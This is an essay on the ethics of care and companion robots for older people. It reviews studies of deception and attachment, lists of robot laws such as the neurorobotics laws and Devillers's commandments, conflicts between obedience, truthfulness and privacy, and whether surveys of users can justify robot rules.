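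Some evidence supports this reply. The Sharkeys describe a study in which children kept treating two robots as possible friends after researchers showed them how the robots worked. In *Let's make up a story*, older adults greeted a storytelling robot warmly and complimented it even though they knew a researcher was helping to run it. Neither result shows exactly what people believed, but the first premise is that significant benefits *require* delusion, a very strong claim to make without testing it.

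Liedo gives a better argument for honesty by identifying what the deceived person loses. Someone who is wrong about a robot makes decisions on bad information, trusts the robot for the wrong reasons, and may feel, when she finds out, that a machine has made a fool of her. On this view, how serious a deception is depends largely on what she does because of it. A woman loses very little by thinking for a moment that a robot dog is pleased to see her, but she loses a good deal if she stops ringing her sister because she thinks the dog would be jealous.

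### Eight sessions with Pepper

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) studied whether worries about deception and attachment are justified in practice at two British retirement villages. They recruited 17 people and excluded two who scored low on a cognitive test, and another couldn't finish. The remaining 14 were aged 61 to 90.

Each of the 14 participants had eight sessions over four weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot, which talked for five to eight minutes at a time about the wonders of the ancient and modern world. Ten participants met an emotive version for four sessions and a neutral version for the other four, in an order that varied from person to person. The remaining four met only the neutral version. The emotive robot spoke faster and at a higher pitch when it was supposed to be happy, and slower and at a lower pitch when it was supposed to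 be sad, and it moved its head and arms to match. An experimenter prompted each step of the conversation from out of sight.

Participants filled in questionnaires after the fourth and eighth sessions and again at a final meeting without the robot. Van Maris and colleagues had no direct measure of deception, so they looked for signs of it in how participants rated the robot, for example whether they found the emotive version more intelligent or more like a social being. They measured attachment with a questionnaire they had adapted from one about attachment to objects.

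The main results were these:

- The ten people who met both versions felt more strongly that Pepper was a social being than the four who met only the neutral one (*p* = 0.046).
- Those ten gave the emotive and neutral versions similar ratings.
- Attachment was mostly low to medium and didn't increase over time. Two people, both from the group of ten, were highly attached when first asked and remained so.
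- Four of the 14 said that they would miss Pepper, though two of the four had scored low on attachment.
- Three people called the robot deceptive once they had heard a definition. All three found this acceptable, because otherwise it would have seemed too much like a machine.

The first result is weak evidence that the display of emotion deceived anyone. Van Maris and colleagues compared the groups on 13 scales of acceptance and perception. If emotion had no effect on any scale and the scales were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. A person can also feel that a robot is a social presence without believing anything false about it, just as readers can feel that a character in a novel is present.

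The lack of a difference between the two versions is a little reassuring, but the neutral robot also feigned some emotion. When a participant described a bad experience of Greece, Pepper's script had it reply, "Sorry to hear that." Van Maris and colleagues list differences in voice and movement between the versions but none in wording, so they may have compared a robot that feigned some emotion with one that feigned slightly more.

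Participants also spent only 40 to 64 minutes with Pepper in total. Thirteen of them had a partner and said they weren't lonely. A widow who talks to a robot every evening for three years could become much more attached to it. Two participants became highly attached within four sessions, which is a reason to study longer use. Van Maris and colleagues say that the sample is too small for clear conclusions and that questionnaires aren't enough.

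### Objections to pretending

People who understand what a robot is may still dislike its pretence. In *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city, and showed each person one-minute videos of three robots. ElliQ is a talking tabletop assistant that makes suggestions without being asked, Vector is a small toylike vehicle, and Biscuit is a furry robot dog.

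None of the 16 people complained that the robots would deceive them, but some objected to having to play along. Gwen, who had avoided false politeness all her life, rejected the robot Biscuit because she would have to act happy with it. "I don't want to pretend to anybody," she said. (The names are pseudonyms.) Stephanie was furious that anyone would think of older people in this way. Carmen half joked that a visitor who caught her talking to a robot would decide it was time for her to move out of her home.

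These women already know that Biscuit is a machine, so a legal duty to tell them wouldn't answer their objection. Coghlan and colleagues warn that encouraging older people to join in the make-believe, as some researchers suggest, could itself seem patronising. A good rule would be to let users choose how much personality the robot shows, starting with very little. Someone who enjoys banter could ask for more, and Gwen wouldn't have to explain to the robot why she dislikes it.

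### A robot cat and a woman with dementia

People can only pretend that a robot is alive if they know it isn't, and dementia can take away that knowledge. Suppose a woman with dementia strokes a robot cat in her care home and believes it is alive. A rule against false statements would not prevent her mistake, because the cat only purrs and the staff have never told her it is real.

An older person may gain a good deal from a companion robot. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review of research on assistive robots, reports that studies frequently describe companion robots as easing loneliness and anxiety. In some cases, regular contact was associated with less agitation. But these findings don't show that mistaking the robot for an animal caused the benefit. Some people may have liked holding something soft that moved.

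Sparrow's argument has little force here because a duty to see the world accurately can't bind someone who can no longer tell the difference, although it might still count against the people who gave her the cat. Liedo's concern about decisions is more useful in practice. If the woman only strokes the cat, her mistake does her almost no harm. If she hides her dinner under the table for it, or refuses to go out with her son because the cat would be lonely, the mistake deprives her of food or company. When its battery runs out, she may think the cat has died, and she might grieve again every week. Staff can prevent this by taking it away to charge before then and telling her truthfully when it will be back.

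Staff needn't correct her every afternoon, since this could upset her and she would probably forget. If she asks whether the cat is alive, they should normally tell her gently that it is a robot. The decision is harder if she asks every day and the answer distresses her each time, because she is upset without gaining any lasting knowledge. Staff could then reasonably say something true that she would like to hear, such as how soft the cat's fur is, without answering her question.

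The Sharkeys describe a smart home, designed for one man with dementia, that helped him in a way that came close to trickery. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed. He could still leave, in which case the system alerted staff. He slept better after the system was installed, and it was much gentler than a locked door. But he may have thought his daughter was in the flat, and if he had gone looking for her, the recording would have made his night worse. A voice he didn't associate with anyone might have worked as well, and his carers could have tried that first.

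A person's views from before she became ill matter too. If a woman with Gwen's views developed dementia, she might come to enjoy a robot dog she would once have found insulting. Her pleasure would be real, and taking the dog away to honour an opinion she no longer remembers would be harsh. Her earlier views are a better reason to offer her something else first, such as visits from a live dog.

### What the Sharkeys feared

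The Sharkeys raise six concerns about robots in the care of older people:

1. Older people may have less human contact.
2. They may feel more like objects and have less control, for instance if a robot lifts them without asking.
3. They may lose privacy.
4. They may lose personal liberty, if robots restrain them or keep them indoors.
5. Robots may deceive them or treat them like children.
6. If older people control the robots, it may be unclear how far a robot should follow their wishes and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

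Loss of human contact differs from the other five because a robot can cause it while doing every job well. If a robot cleans an older woman's floor, nobody needs to send a cleaner, who may have been the only person she spoke to that day. A video link can have the same effect, because a son who can look in on his mother through a robot may be less likely to visit her.

A rule for the robot could be: "Help the older person see the people she wants to see, and never discourage a visit." But the robot doesn't decide whether the cleaner comes, so the Sharkeys also suggest guidelines on how long a person may be left alone with a robot.

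The concern about losing human contact rests partly on health research. In a study of 2,513 Japanese-American men, those whose social lives shrank between midlife and old age had a higher risk of dementia. Another study followed 823 older people in Chicago and found that lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. These studies don't prove that isolation causes dementia, because people in the early stages of the disease may withdraw from others before diagnosis. Human contact is still valuable even if it doesn't prevent dementia.

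Robots might make up for some of the lost human contact. The Sharkeys describe an experiment in which residents of long-term care facilities became less lonely whether they spent time with an AIBO robot dog or a real dog. The comparison group had no visits from either. The Sharkeys object that almost anything might help people whose days are so empty, and that a visitor who held their hands and chatted might have helped more. The novelty can also wear off. The director of one Japanese care home said that residents lost interest in a talking robot after about a month and that stuffed animals were more popular.

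### People who want the company

Some older people would like a robot's company anyway. Beth, whom Coghlan and colleagues interviewed, was very lonely and would sit in her wheelchair in her front yard, hoping to chat with passers-by. She liked ElliQ because its chatter "breaks the silence of the day". Many participants warmed to Biscuit, and Calvin liked the idea of having company only when he wanted it.

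Others found ElliQ rude, intrusive or bossy. Their opinions of it often matched their feelings about human company. Phoebe, who said of visitors that "they're squashing the air out of me", didn't want more conversation from anybody. The 16 participants saw only short, flattering videos, always in the same order, so their answers are better evidence of what people value in company than of who would enjoy living with a robot.

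Larger groups were also divided. *Are we ready for robots that care for us?* reports that 39.5% of participants with mild cognitive impairment were interested in a robot's company, compared with 32.3% of carers and 28.2% of healthy older adults. The healthy older adults who saw some value in a robot's company thought it might help isolated or depressed people, but not themselves. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older people rated a robot more highly as a companion than professional carers did. Carers who assume that nobody would want a robot companion may therefore be wrong.

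People can like a robot's company without accepting it as a substitute for a person's. *Are we ready for robots that care for us?* reports that interest in a robot depended on its main purpose not being to replace people, and the ACCOMPANY groups took a similar view.

### Helping the robot

Some roboticists have experimented with "mutual care", in which the older person also helps the robot. The idea addresses the Sharkeys' worry that a robot makes people feel like objects. Someone who only receives help may come to feel useless, and sometimes helping the robot may lessen that feeling.

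Whether a robot's request for help is honest depends on whether it needs the help. My Real Baby, a robot doll that the Sharkeys describe, cries when nobody has fed it, though it can't be hungry. A robot that can't reach a dropped spoon and asks an older woman to pick it up does need help. One resident in Stegner and colleagues' research wanted to help the robot Stretch to stop it from knocking things over. Designers shouldn't make a robot clumsier than it has to be so that its user feels needed. They also shouldn't make the robot rely on her help for anything urgent, because she may need it most when she can't bend down.

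### When a robot replaces the home help

Human contact isn't always good. The Sharkeys quote a woman whose husband, a very private man, spent an hour and a half in a hospital bed asking for a urine bottle. A robot that brought one at once would have spared him the humiliation. They suggest that some frail people might prefer a robot's help with washing or using the toilet. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* sets out a related argument, that a small loss of human contact may be acceptable if robots ease the strain on carers and so improve the care they give. The rule should therefore protect the human contact a person wants, since someone who prefers a robot's help in the bathroom may still want human company at lunch.

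But the people who pay for care may see a robot as a way to save money. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, link the interest in care robots to a persistent shortage of care workers and note that Japan already subsidises care facilities that buy robots. One French carer in the ACCOMPANY groups pointed out that a home help comes for two or three hours a week, while a robot can work ten hours a day.

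Suppose the 82-year-old sees her daughter for two hours a week and her home help for three, and the council replaces the home help with a robot that is active for ten hours a day. If the council counts the robot as company, her weekly total rises from 5 hours to 72, but her time with other people falls from five hours to two. The council should count human contact separately, and it shouldn't need the robot to do so. The Sharkeys suggest that a companion robot could track how much human contact its user has and alert carers if there is too little. This might help somebody whose family has forgotten her, but it would also mean recording every visitor, and it could lead a well-meaning volunteer to visit Phoebe when she doesn't want company.

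The council could ask the 82-year-old woman whether she is happy with the robot, but her answer may be hard to interpret. Some residents told Stegner and colleagues that they valued the robot's help because they felt they were otherwise a burden on their carers. The woman may say yes because she prefers the robot, or because she does not want to be a nuisance. The council could learn more by letting her try the robot while the home help still comes, and then asking which of them she would miss.

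## Lists of new laws and commandments for assistive robots

Rules on recording, honesty and human contact would be easier to use in one short list with rules on harm and obedience. Several researchers have written lists of laws for real robots, from motorised leg braces to talking companions. They mostly kept Asimov's form, a few brief rules that seem to address the robot itself, but changed much of what the rules require.

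### Three laws for rehabilitation robots

Iosa, Morone and colleagues (2016), in *The Three Laws of Neurorobotics*, rewrote Asimov's laws for robots that help people recover movement after a stroke or other damage to the nervous system. One such robot, the Lokomat, guides a patient's legs with a motorised brace while she walks on a treadmill. In paraphrase, the new laws are:

1. The robot may not injure a patient or allow a patient to come to harm.
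2. It must obey therapists, unless an order conflicts with the law on harm.
3. It must adapt to the patient's abilities, and do so transparently, unless this conflicts with the laws on harm and obedience.

Iosa and colleagues based these laws on published research, not on a survey of patients. Trials of the robots had given inconsistent results, some therapists thought the robots might replace them, and engineers weren't sure what a rehabilitation robot should do.

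The new laws keep Asimov's order, but they protect fewer people and give fewer people authority over the robot. A brace that swings into a therapist's arm breaks none of them, because the only harm they mention is harm to patients. This is probably an oversight, and replacing "patient" with "person" would fix it. The new laws also leave out self-protection, which matters less in a clinic than in a home because clinic staff can replace a broken machine.

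### Lost time as harm

Iosa and colleagues broaden "harm" to include the time a patient spends on an ineffective robot, because she could have spent it on better treatment. They therefore want companies to test rehabilitation robots in stages, as drug companies test medicines. The tests would start with 6 to 12 patients and end with a controlled trial large enough to show whether the robot works. The company could sell the robot only after that trial. Iosa and colleagues complain that companies often sell robots before testing them.

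This is a sensible concern, since a patient who trains on a useless machine for six weeks loses six weeks of therapy even if the machine doesn't hurt her. How much she loses depends on what other therapy she could have had. Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient gains 10 points of arm function from an hour with a therapist and 8 from an hour with a robot. If a therapist is free, she gains 2 fewer points per hour with the robot. If four patients must share one therapist for an hour without robots, each gets 15 minutes and gains 2.5 points. One physiotherapist can supervise up to four robots, according to research that Iosa and colleagues cite, so with robots each patient could train for the full hour and gain 8 points.

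A hospital could therefore make a second-rate robot look harmless by employing fewer therapists. Iosa and colleagues oppose saving money this way and would rather save it through better recoveries and shorter hospital stays.

It is also hard to establish how well the robots work. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, reviewed arm-training robots in 2008 and found that patients who used them were no more likely to improve in everyday activities, though their arms might get stronger. Its 2012 update, with 666 patients instead of 328, found that they were more likely to improve in everyday activities but no more likely to get stronger. Iosa and colleagues trust the later review more because it is larger. They also say that robots work best when therapists tailor them to each patient, which makes it difficult to give everyone in a trial the same treatment. A trial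 could perhaps standardise how therapists choose the settings and let the settings vary.

The wider meaning of harm causes a different problem if the robot applies it. Suppose a therapist chooses an easy exercise because the patient is discouraged, and the robot calculates that a harder one would do more for her arm. The easy exercise then counts as harm because it wastes some of her time, so the law would have the robot overrule the therapist. Iosa and colleagues instead say that a robot should disobey only when its sensors indicate a risk to the patient, and they leave the therapist to judge when a task is too demoralising. In effect, "harm" has a wide meaning for the company that sells the robot and a narrow one for the robot, and it would be clearer to write these as two separate rules.

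### Obeying the therapist

Iosa and colleagues think that robots caught on faster in surgery than in rehabilitation because a surgical robot helps the surgeon, whereas a rehabilitation robot seems to replace the therapist. Their law on obedience therefore makes the robot a tool in the therapist's hands. But the comparison leaves out the patient, who is usually asleep during a major operation but is awake during an exercise and can say that her shoulder hurts.

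Under the neurorobotics laws, the robot needn't listen to the patient. Iosa and colleagues expect the therapist to ask her about pain, fatigue and distress, which they say sensors can hardly measure. That works if the therapist is beside her, but less well if the therapist is watching three other patients. A better rule would let only the therapist start or intensify an exercise but let the patient stop it at any time. She might stop too early and recover less, but she is entitled to take that risk.

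There is some evidence that a sense of control helps. In one study that Iosa and colleagues cite, anxious patients did worse in robotic therapy but not in conventional therapy. Patients who saw themselves as mainly responsible for their own recovery did better with the robot. These results are a reason to include a stop button in a trial, though they don't show that it would improve recovery, since confident patients may differ in other ways.

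Iosa and colleagues also use "disobedience" for a machine that doesn't do what its controls indicate. The Gait Trainer, which moves a patient's feet through a walking pattern, has a speed selector that sets how long each step takes. The displayed speed is correct only at the longest step length, because speed is step length divided by step time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step takes half a second and the longest step is 0.6 metres. The machine displays 1.2 metres a second, even when a patient taking 0.4-metre steps is walking at 0.8. The therapist may then think the patient is doing much better than she is.

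The law on transparent adaptation is meant to prevent such misunderstandings. When a therapist raises the speed on a Lokomat, the steps get quicker but not longer, and the therapist has to adjust the hip movement by hand and check that the feet aren't landing too hard. Iosa and colleagues want the robot to make the related changes itself and show them to the therapist.

A version of this law would help the hypothetical 82-year-old. If her robot learns that she gets up late on Sundays and moves her tablet reminder from eight to nine, it should tell her about the change. Otherwise she may hear nothing at eight and assume she has already taken the tablet.

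### Devillers's eleven commandments

Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at France's national research organisation (CNRS), studies how people talk to machines. Her book *Des robots et des hommes* (*Robots and Humans*, 2017) begins with a story set in 2025, in which five people in a Paris apartment building receive humanoid robots to keep them company, prevent falls and watch over their health. Each user decides whether the robot learns nothing, learns, or adapts to their habits as a companion. The epilogue adds eleven commandments to the Three Laws and the Zeroth Law, according to Dolbeau-Bandin's (2018) review, *Laurence Devillers, Des robots et des hommes, mythes, fantasmes et réalité*. Devillers meant the commandments to help people build social robots that behave ethically and safely, and Dolbeau-Bandin sees them as a way to open a public discussion.

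Devillers drew the commandments partly from older people's experiences with robots. She described her research to French legislators in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 48* (2018). After many experiments with older patients at the Broca hospital and in retirement homes, she concluded that people readily project human abilities onto machines. They will think a robot that resembles a person is more intelligent than a piece of furniture or a shiny robot like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, even if all three run the same software. People write to ask her what their robot vacuum cleaner is thinking when it stops in the middle of the living room.

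At the hearing, she suggested that designers could make a machine that presents itself as a machine, rather than as "Alexa" or "Sophia". In CNRS Le Journal's *Real Humans revu par les chercheurs (2)*, the roboticist Raja Chatila similarly thinks that users must be fully aware that robots are only objects, because frail people could otherwise become dependent on them and even weaker. But a plain name may not achieve much. The same article reports that older people in a test flat in Grenoble started chatting to prototype robots designed to close the shutters.

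Devillers also suggested a machine that disconnects after a set time. This could keep a lonely person from spending all day with a robot, but it conflicts with a rule on preventing harm. If the 82-year-old's robot switches off at 9 p.m. and she falls at 10, it can't help her. The designers could avoid this by having the robot stop conversing at 9 but keep its fall detector on.

Even then, it isn't clear that she needs a limit. The retirement-village study of Pepper lasted only four weeks, which is too short to tell. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024) recommends large, long-term studies, in realistic settings, of how social robots affect people's attachments, decisions and relationships with one another. Until researchers have done such studies, the woman should choose her own limit, if she wants one.

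In DirectIndustry e-magazine's *Interview. Should We Fear Smart Robots?* (2020), Devillers adds that robots should comply with the values of the country they are in, much as employers comply with its labour laws. This is reasonable where a country has written its values into law. But in the ACCOMPANY focus groups, older people and professional carers in the same country often disagreed, and labour laws don't govern how people run their families. If most people in a country think a daughter should know everything about her mother's health, a robot that followed the national view would ignore a mother who disagreed.

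### Laws about good products

Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* gives another list, with five very short laws: robots should not kill, should obey the law, should be good products, should be truthful and should be identifiable. The article expresses doubt that anyone can write rules of behaviour that work for robots everywhere. The ban on killing is aimed at people, who shouldn't legally be able to arm a robot, except perhaps in the armed forces or as first responders.

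This ban is far too weak for a robot in a home. A robot that broke an older woman's hip would still comply with it, so her protection would have to come from national law and from the requirement that the robot be a good product.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have sold robots on a large scale, has also written laws about quality. They apply to robots in everyday use, not to research demonstrations, where researchers do everything they can to help the robot succeed. Customers and their relatives have to manage without that help. One of his concerns is what a robot's appearance leads people to expect of it. If a robot has two hands, for example, an older woman may reasonably expect it to open a jar.

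Product quality and ethics overlap, but one way to separate them is to ask whether a fault would still matter if the user knew about it beforehand. If the 82-year-old knows that the robot can't open jars, she can buy a jar opener. A robot that can't detect falls in the garden is a more serious problem, because it endangers her if nobody has told her. But telling people about a fault isn't always enough. A robot that bruises her whenever it lifts her still harms her if she has no other way to get out of bed.

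Rules about manners don't need a place among a robot's main laws, because manners should give way to almost any serious concern. A robot that talks over an older person's favourite radio programme is rude, and a good designer would prevent this, but the robot should interrupt at once if the kitchen is on fire.

### How the lists compare

The table compares three of the lists. Its last column gives a rough judgement of what kind of rule each one is.

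| Rule | Three Laws | Neurorobotics laws | Five laws | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't injure people | Yes, anyone | Yes, patients | Only "do not kill" | Ethics |
| Don't let people come to harm | Yes, anyone | Yes, patients | No | Ethics |
| Obey people | Yes, anyone | Yes, therapists | No, but obey the law | Depends on the order |
| Protect yourself | Yes | No | No | Product quality, unless someone depends on the robot |
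| Work well for the user | No | Yes | Yes | Product quality, unless someone relies on a hidden fault |
| Be open or truthful | No | Yes, about how the robot adapts | Yes | Ethics |

Only the rule against injury appears in all three lists, but whom it protects, and from what, differs between them. Both newer lists limit or drop the requirement to obey people and add one for some kind of openness.

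None of the three lists has a rule of its own on privacy, personal liberty or human contact, which are among the six concerns in *Granny and the robots*. The five laws cover privacy and liberty as far as the law of the country does. The neurorobotics laws keep a therapist involved, but mainly to support the treatment. A designer who copied the rules that recur across the lists would therefore miss much of what worries people about robots in the home.

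### "Tell her I'm at home"

Suppose the 82-year-old is about to leave for her hill walk. She tells the robot, "If my daughter rings, tell her I'm at home." A rule to obey her now conflicts with a rule to be truthful.

The lists give different answers:

- Under the Three Laws, the robot must obey unless the lie could lead to harm. It could, because nobody will look for her on the hill if her daughter thinks she is at home. On a strict reading, the robot must refuse to lie, and it may also have to tell her daughter about the walk.
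- Under the neurorobotics laws, the robot has no duty to obey her, since she isn't a therapist. They require openness about how the robot adapts, but they don't cover telephone calls.
- Under the five laws, the robot must not lie. But they don't require it to keep her secret either.

None of these answers is quite right. The woman's right to keep her walk private doesn't entitle her to have a machine deceive her daughter. The robot can protect her privacy without deceiving her daughter by telling the daughter that it doesn't answer questions about where her mother is.

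This works only if the robot gives the same reply every time. Suppose the woman is out on one in five of the mornings when her daughter rings. If the robot says "She's at home" on the other four and refuses to answer on the fifth, the refusal raises the probability that she is out from 20% to 100%. If the robot always refuses, the probability stays at 20%, but her daughter can't get a quick answer on days when her mother wouldn't mind. The robot should explain this when the woman first gives the order, and she should decide whether always refusing is worth that inconvenience.

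Privacy can conflict with human contact as well. Romeo is a humanoid robot that the French company Aldebaran developed as a personal assistant. In Génération Robots' *Romeo, NAO's big brother robot*, Aldebaran's research director, Rodolphe Gelin, suggests that it could improve the social life of retirement homes by comparing what different residents tell it. If two residents say they miss playing chess, the robot could do a lot of good by bringing them together. But if both say they have lost a child, one of them may have told the robot because she didn't want to discuss it with her neighbours.

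In this case the robot should ask before it passes anything on. It could ask each chess player, "Would you like me to find you an opponent?" and introduce them only if both say yes. It shouldn't ask the bereaved woman whether she would like to meet "someone else who has lost a child", because in a small home she might guess who it is.

### What happens when a list grows

Adding a rule can fix a fault in the existing list. For example, the Three Laws allow a robot to lie to an older person's daughter if the lie harms no one, and a rule on truthfulness would forbid this. But each new rule can also conflict with any rule already on the list. A list of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so Asimov's three laws form three pairs. Adding the Zeroth Law and Devillers's eleven commandments brings the total to 15 rules and 105 pairs.

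Many of those pairs can't conflict. A robot that does nothing complies with every rule that only forbids things, so two such rules, like bans on lying and on filming in the bathroom, are always compatible. Two rules can conflict only if at least one requires the robot to act, as the inaction clause and the Second Law do. If 12 of the 15 rules are prohibitions, 66 of the 105 pairs contain only prohibitions, which leaves 39 that could conflict.

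There is good reason to write new rules as prohibitions where possible, because prohibitions are easier to combine with other rules. A robot can obey "Never state anything false" by staying silent, but it can't obey "Tell people everything they need to know" that way. Designers can't write every rule as a prohibition, though, because a robot could then obey them all by doing nothing, which wouldn't help anyone.

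Ranking the rules strictly would settle the remaining conflicts, but often badly. If truthfulness ranks below preventing harm, the robot must tell the 82-year-old that the road to the hill is closed when the path is only slightly icy, because the lie reduces her risk a little. If truthfulness ranks above preventing harm, the robot may not lie even to a burglar who asks whether anyone else is in the house. It could refuse to answer, but sometimes only a false "yes" might make him leave.

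A new rule at the bottom of a strictly ranked list also has very little effect, because the rules above it already settle almost every case, just as the First Law leaves almost no cases for the Second. A privacy rule in tenth place, for example, would hardly ever protect anyone.

### An order for the home

A workable order would let a rule take priority only when enough is at stake. For the 82-year-old's robot, it might look like this:

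1. If someone is in danger of serious injury and has not accepted that danger, help them or call for help.
2. Don't injure, deceive or spy on anyone, whoever gives the order.
3. Within those limits, do what the woman tells you about her own body, home and time, and stop touching anyone who asks you to stop.
4. If she has given no instruction, keep to the routine she agreed to.

This order handles several of the earlier cases fairly well. The robot carries her bag up the hill because she has accepted the risk of falling. It won't tell her daughter that she is at home when she isn't. If she slips in the kitchen and wants to rest on the floor, it waits, but it calls for help if she stops answering, because she hasn't agreed to lie there unconscious. The robot is also allowed to bruise a child's arm to pull the child away from hot oil, which a flat ban on injury would forbid.

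The order doesn't resolve conflicts within a single rule, such as whom to help first if the woman and a visitor both fall. It may also allow the robot to lie to prevent a serious injury, for example to keep a confused woman from walking onto a motorway. Some people would accept the lie, while others would want the robot to stand in her way and tell her the truth.

The word "serious" also brings back the problem of thresholds. Suppose she climbs on a chair every day to reach a shelf, with a 0.0008 chance of serious injury each time. The risk on any one day is small, so the robot should leave her alone, but over a year the chance of at least one such injury is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)³⁶⁵, or about 25%. The robot could tell her the yearly figure once and offer to move the things she uses most to a lower shelf, but it shouldn't stop her on some arbitrary day.

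## Whether users' views can justify a rule

Designers who can't decide how serious a danger must be before a robot steps in could ask older people. The ACCOMPANY focus groups mostly wanted Louis's robot to call for help after a fall even if he objected. This finding alone doesn't show that a robot ought to do so.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Most people in a study wanted the robot to call for help after a fall, even if its user objected.
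2. If most people in a study want a robot to do something, it ought to do it.
3. So the robot ought to call for help after a fall, even if its user objects.

Researchers often give the finding and the recommendation but leave out the premise that connects them. Salloch, Schildmann and Vollmann (2012), in *Empirical research in medical ethics*, call such work "cryptonormative", meaning that it relies on an unstated moral assumption. One of their examples is a survey of French nurses, in which those with training in palliative care were less likely to support legalising assisted suicide. The researchers who ran it recommended more training. Salloch and colleagues point out that this could amount to quietly opposing legalisation without giving an argument.

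The connecting premise in the argument about falls is false as it stands. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists results from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected over 40 million preferences about how driverless cars should distribute harm. People preferred to save the young over the elderly, and those of high social status over those of low status. If popularity were enough to justify a rule, a care-home robot should answer a retired judge's call before a retired cleaner's. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, conclude that such preferences can't directly determine policy but that policymakers shouldn't disregard them.

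Researchers in the field are cautious about this step. Mihailov, Provoost and Wangmo (2022), in *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics*, interviewed 25 of them. All accepted that empirical studies can help people understand the context of a moral problem and identify new problems. They disagreed most about using studies to make moral recommendations or justify principles.

A better premise has to include a reason why older people's views count. Perhaps they have consented to the rule, or know their own lives better than a designer does. Perhaps a fair procedure gave them a say, or the rule fits judgements they would keep after careful thought.

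### Consent and knowledge of one's own life

Consent is the strongest reason for a rule, but only for the person who consents. If the invented 82-year-old tells her robot to call a neighbour after she has spent ten minutes on the floor, it ought to do so because she has authorised it. Her consent does not authorise the robot to do the same for her sister. People in a focus group have consented only to take part in it, so the views they give there do not count as consent to a rule.

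An older person's consent also depends on how well she understands what she is agreeing to, and people can feel quite differently about a robot they have used than about one they have only imagined. Robohub's *Survey* (2016) mentions a study in 27 European countries in which over half of respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care. Studies of care robots in use have generally found positive attitudes, though some of this difference may come from who volunteers. Still, if opinions about imagined robots were enough to justify rules, they might justify banning care robots altogether.

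Short trials help only a little, because an older person can't tell from an hour with a robot like Pepper whether a daily reminder will annoy her by the sixth month. So a provider should ask her again after she has lived with the robot for a while.

What people know about their own lives can also support a rule for others. If many people who have fallen describe an anxious visit from relatives as humiliating, designers learn of a harm that the next user may also suffer. Their accounts are good evidence of how a rule would harm her, but they don't show how to weigh that harm against her relatives' worry.

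But researchers often ask people who lack this experience. In *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, Osypka, Dziechciaz and colleagues (2026) showed a video of a robot helping an older person to 475 Polish nursing students, whose average age was under 26. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students gave 1.9 to the statement that older people are prepared to interact with a robot, and 4.3 to the statement that a robot may tell relatives or caregivers about an older person's behaviour or health problems. They agreed that the robot's owner should be able to switch it off when friends visit (4.1), but also that it should switch itself back on after a set period (4.0).

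Osypka and colleagues wanted to know how future nurses would receive such robots, so students were the right people to ask. But the students' answers are poor evidence of whether an 82-year-old woman wants her daughter to hear about her health, or would mind the robot turning on while her friends are still there.

### People missing from the studies

Even studies of older people often leave out the frailest. *Ageism in the Discourse and Practice of Designing Digital Technology*, a review of design studies, found that 36.7% excluded some older people through their recruitment methods or criteria. Ten studies left out people who weren't physically active or "healthy enough", even where the technology was meant for isolated people at home. Of six studies designing technology for people with dementia or their caregivers, three didn't directly involve anyone with dementia.

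*Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness* reviewed 33 studies of social robots and found that 16 focused on people with dementia. But a study can show that a robot pet calms a person with dementia without finding out whether she would let it report on her.

The people with dementia who do take part may also be only mildly affected. *Usability and Acceptance of the Embodied Conversational Agent Anne* describes a home trial of an on-screen assistant for people with dementia. The trial admitted only those who could give written consent and scored between 24 and 27 on a common 30-point test of mental functioning. *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness*, a plan for a trial in Canadian care homes, excludes people who have moderate to severe dementia or can't consent.

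Requiring consent protects people from research they don't understand, but it also means that researchers know least about the people for whom somebody else will have to choose the rules. Carers can still watch how these people react. A woman who pushes a robot away whenever it speaks has given some evidence about how often it should speak, even if she can't discuss it.

Other people join a study but are left out of its results. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* reports on a Paris hospital study that recruited 41 older people and analysed 28. The reasons for exclusion included technical faults and refusal to engage with the robot. As an invented example, if 21 of the 28 had liked the robot, the result would be 75%. The figure for all 41 would be 51% if none of the 13 excluded people liked it and 83% if all of them did. The exclusions made sense for an analysis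 of filmed conversations, but anyone writing a rule should count the refusals, because refusing to talk to a robot is a fairly clear opinion of it.

### A survey about Annie

Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems, who announced their survey on Robohub, think that asking the people concerned can help make a robot's rules legitimate. They compare it to how a society arrives at its norms. A survey is also cheap, usually costing less than a dollar per response, and anyone can read the resulting rules. To test the idea, they played the part of developers choosing rules for an imaginary care robot.

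In their scenario, Annie refuses medicine that her doctor has prescribed, and without it she will develop a particular condition. They used eight non-fatal conditions, ranging from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. For each one, respondents marked which of 12 actions the robot might permissibly take:

| Actions concerning privacy | Actions concerning autonomy |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Accept her decision |
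| Record her decision privately, for use in an emergency | Repeat the request |
| Text a trusted person she has chosen | Refuse her other orders until she takes the medicine |
| Text her doctor | Take away entertainment, such as television |
| Text a list of people her doctor has chosen | Restrict where she can go |
| Text people who have asked to hear about problems | Restrain her and force her to take it |

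Vanderelst and Willems recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept 223 of the 304 people who finished, removing those who failed a check question or didn't appear to have a unique internet address in the United States. The respondents were aged 19 to 67, with a median of 34, and few worked in health care.

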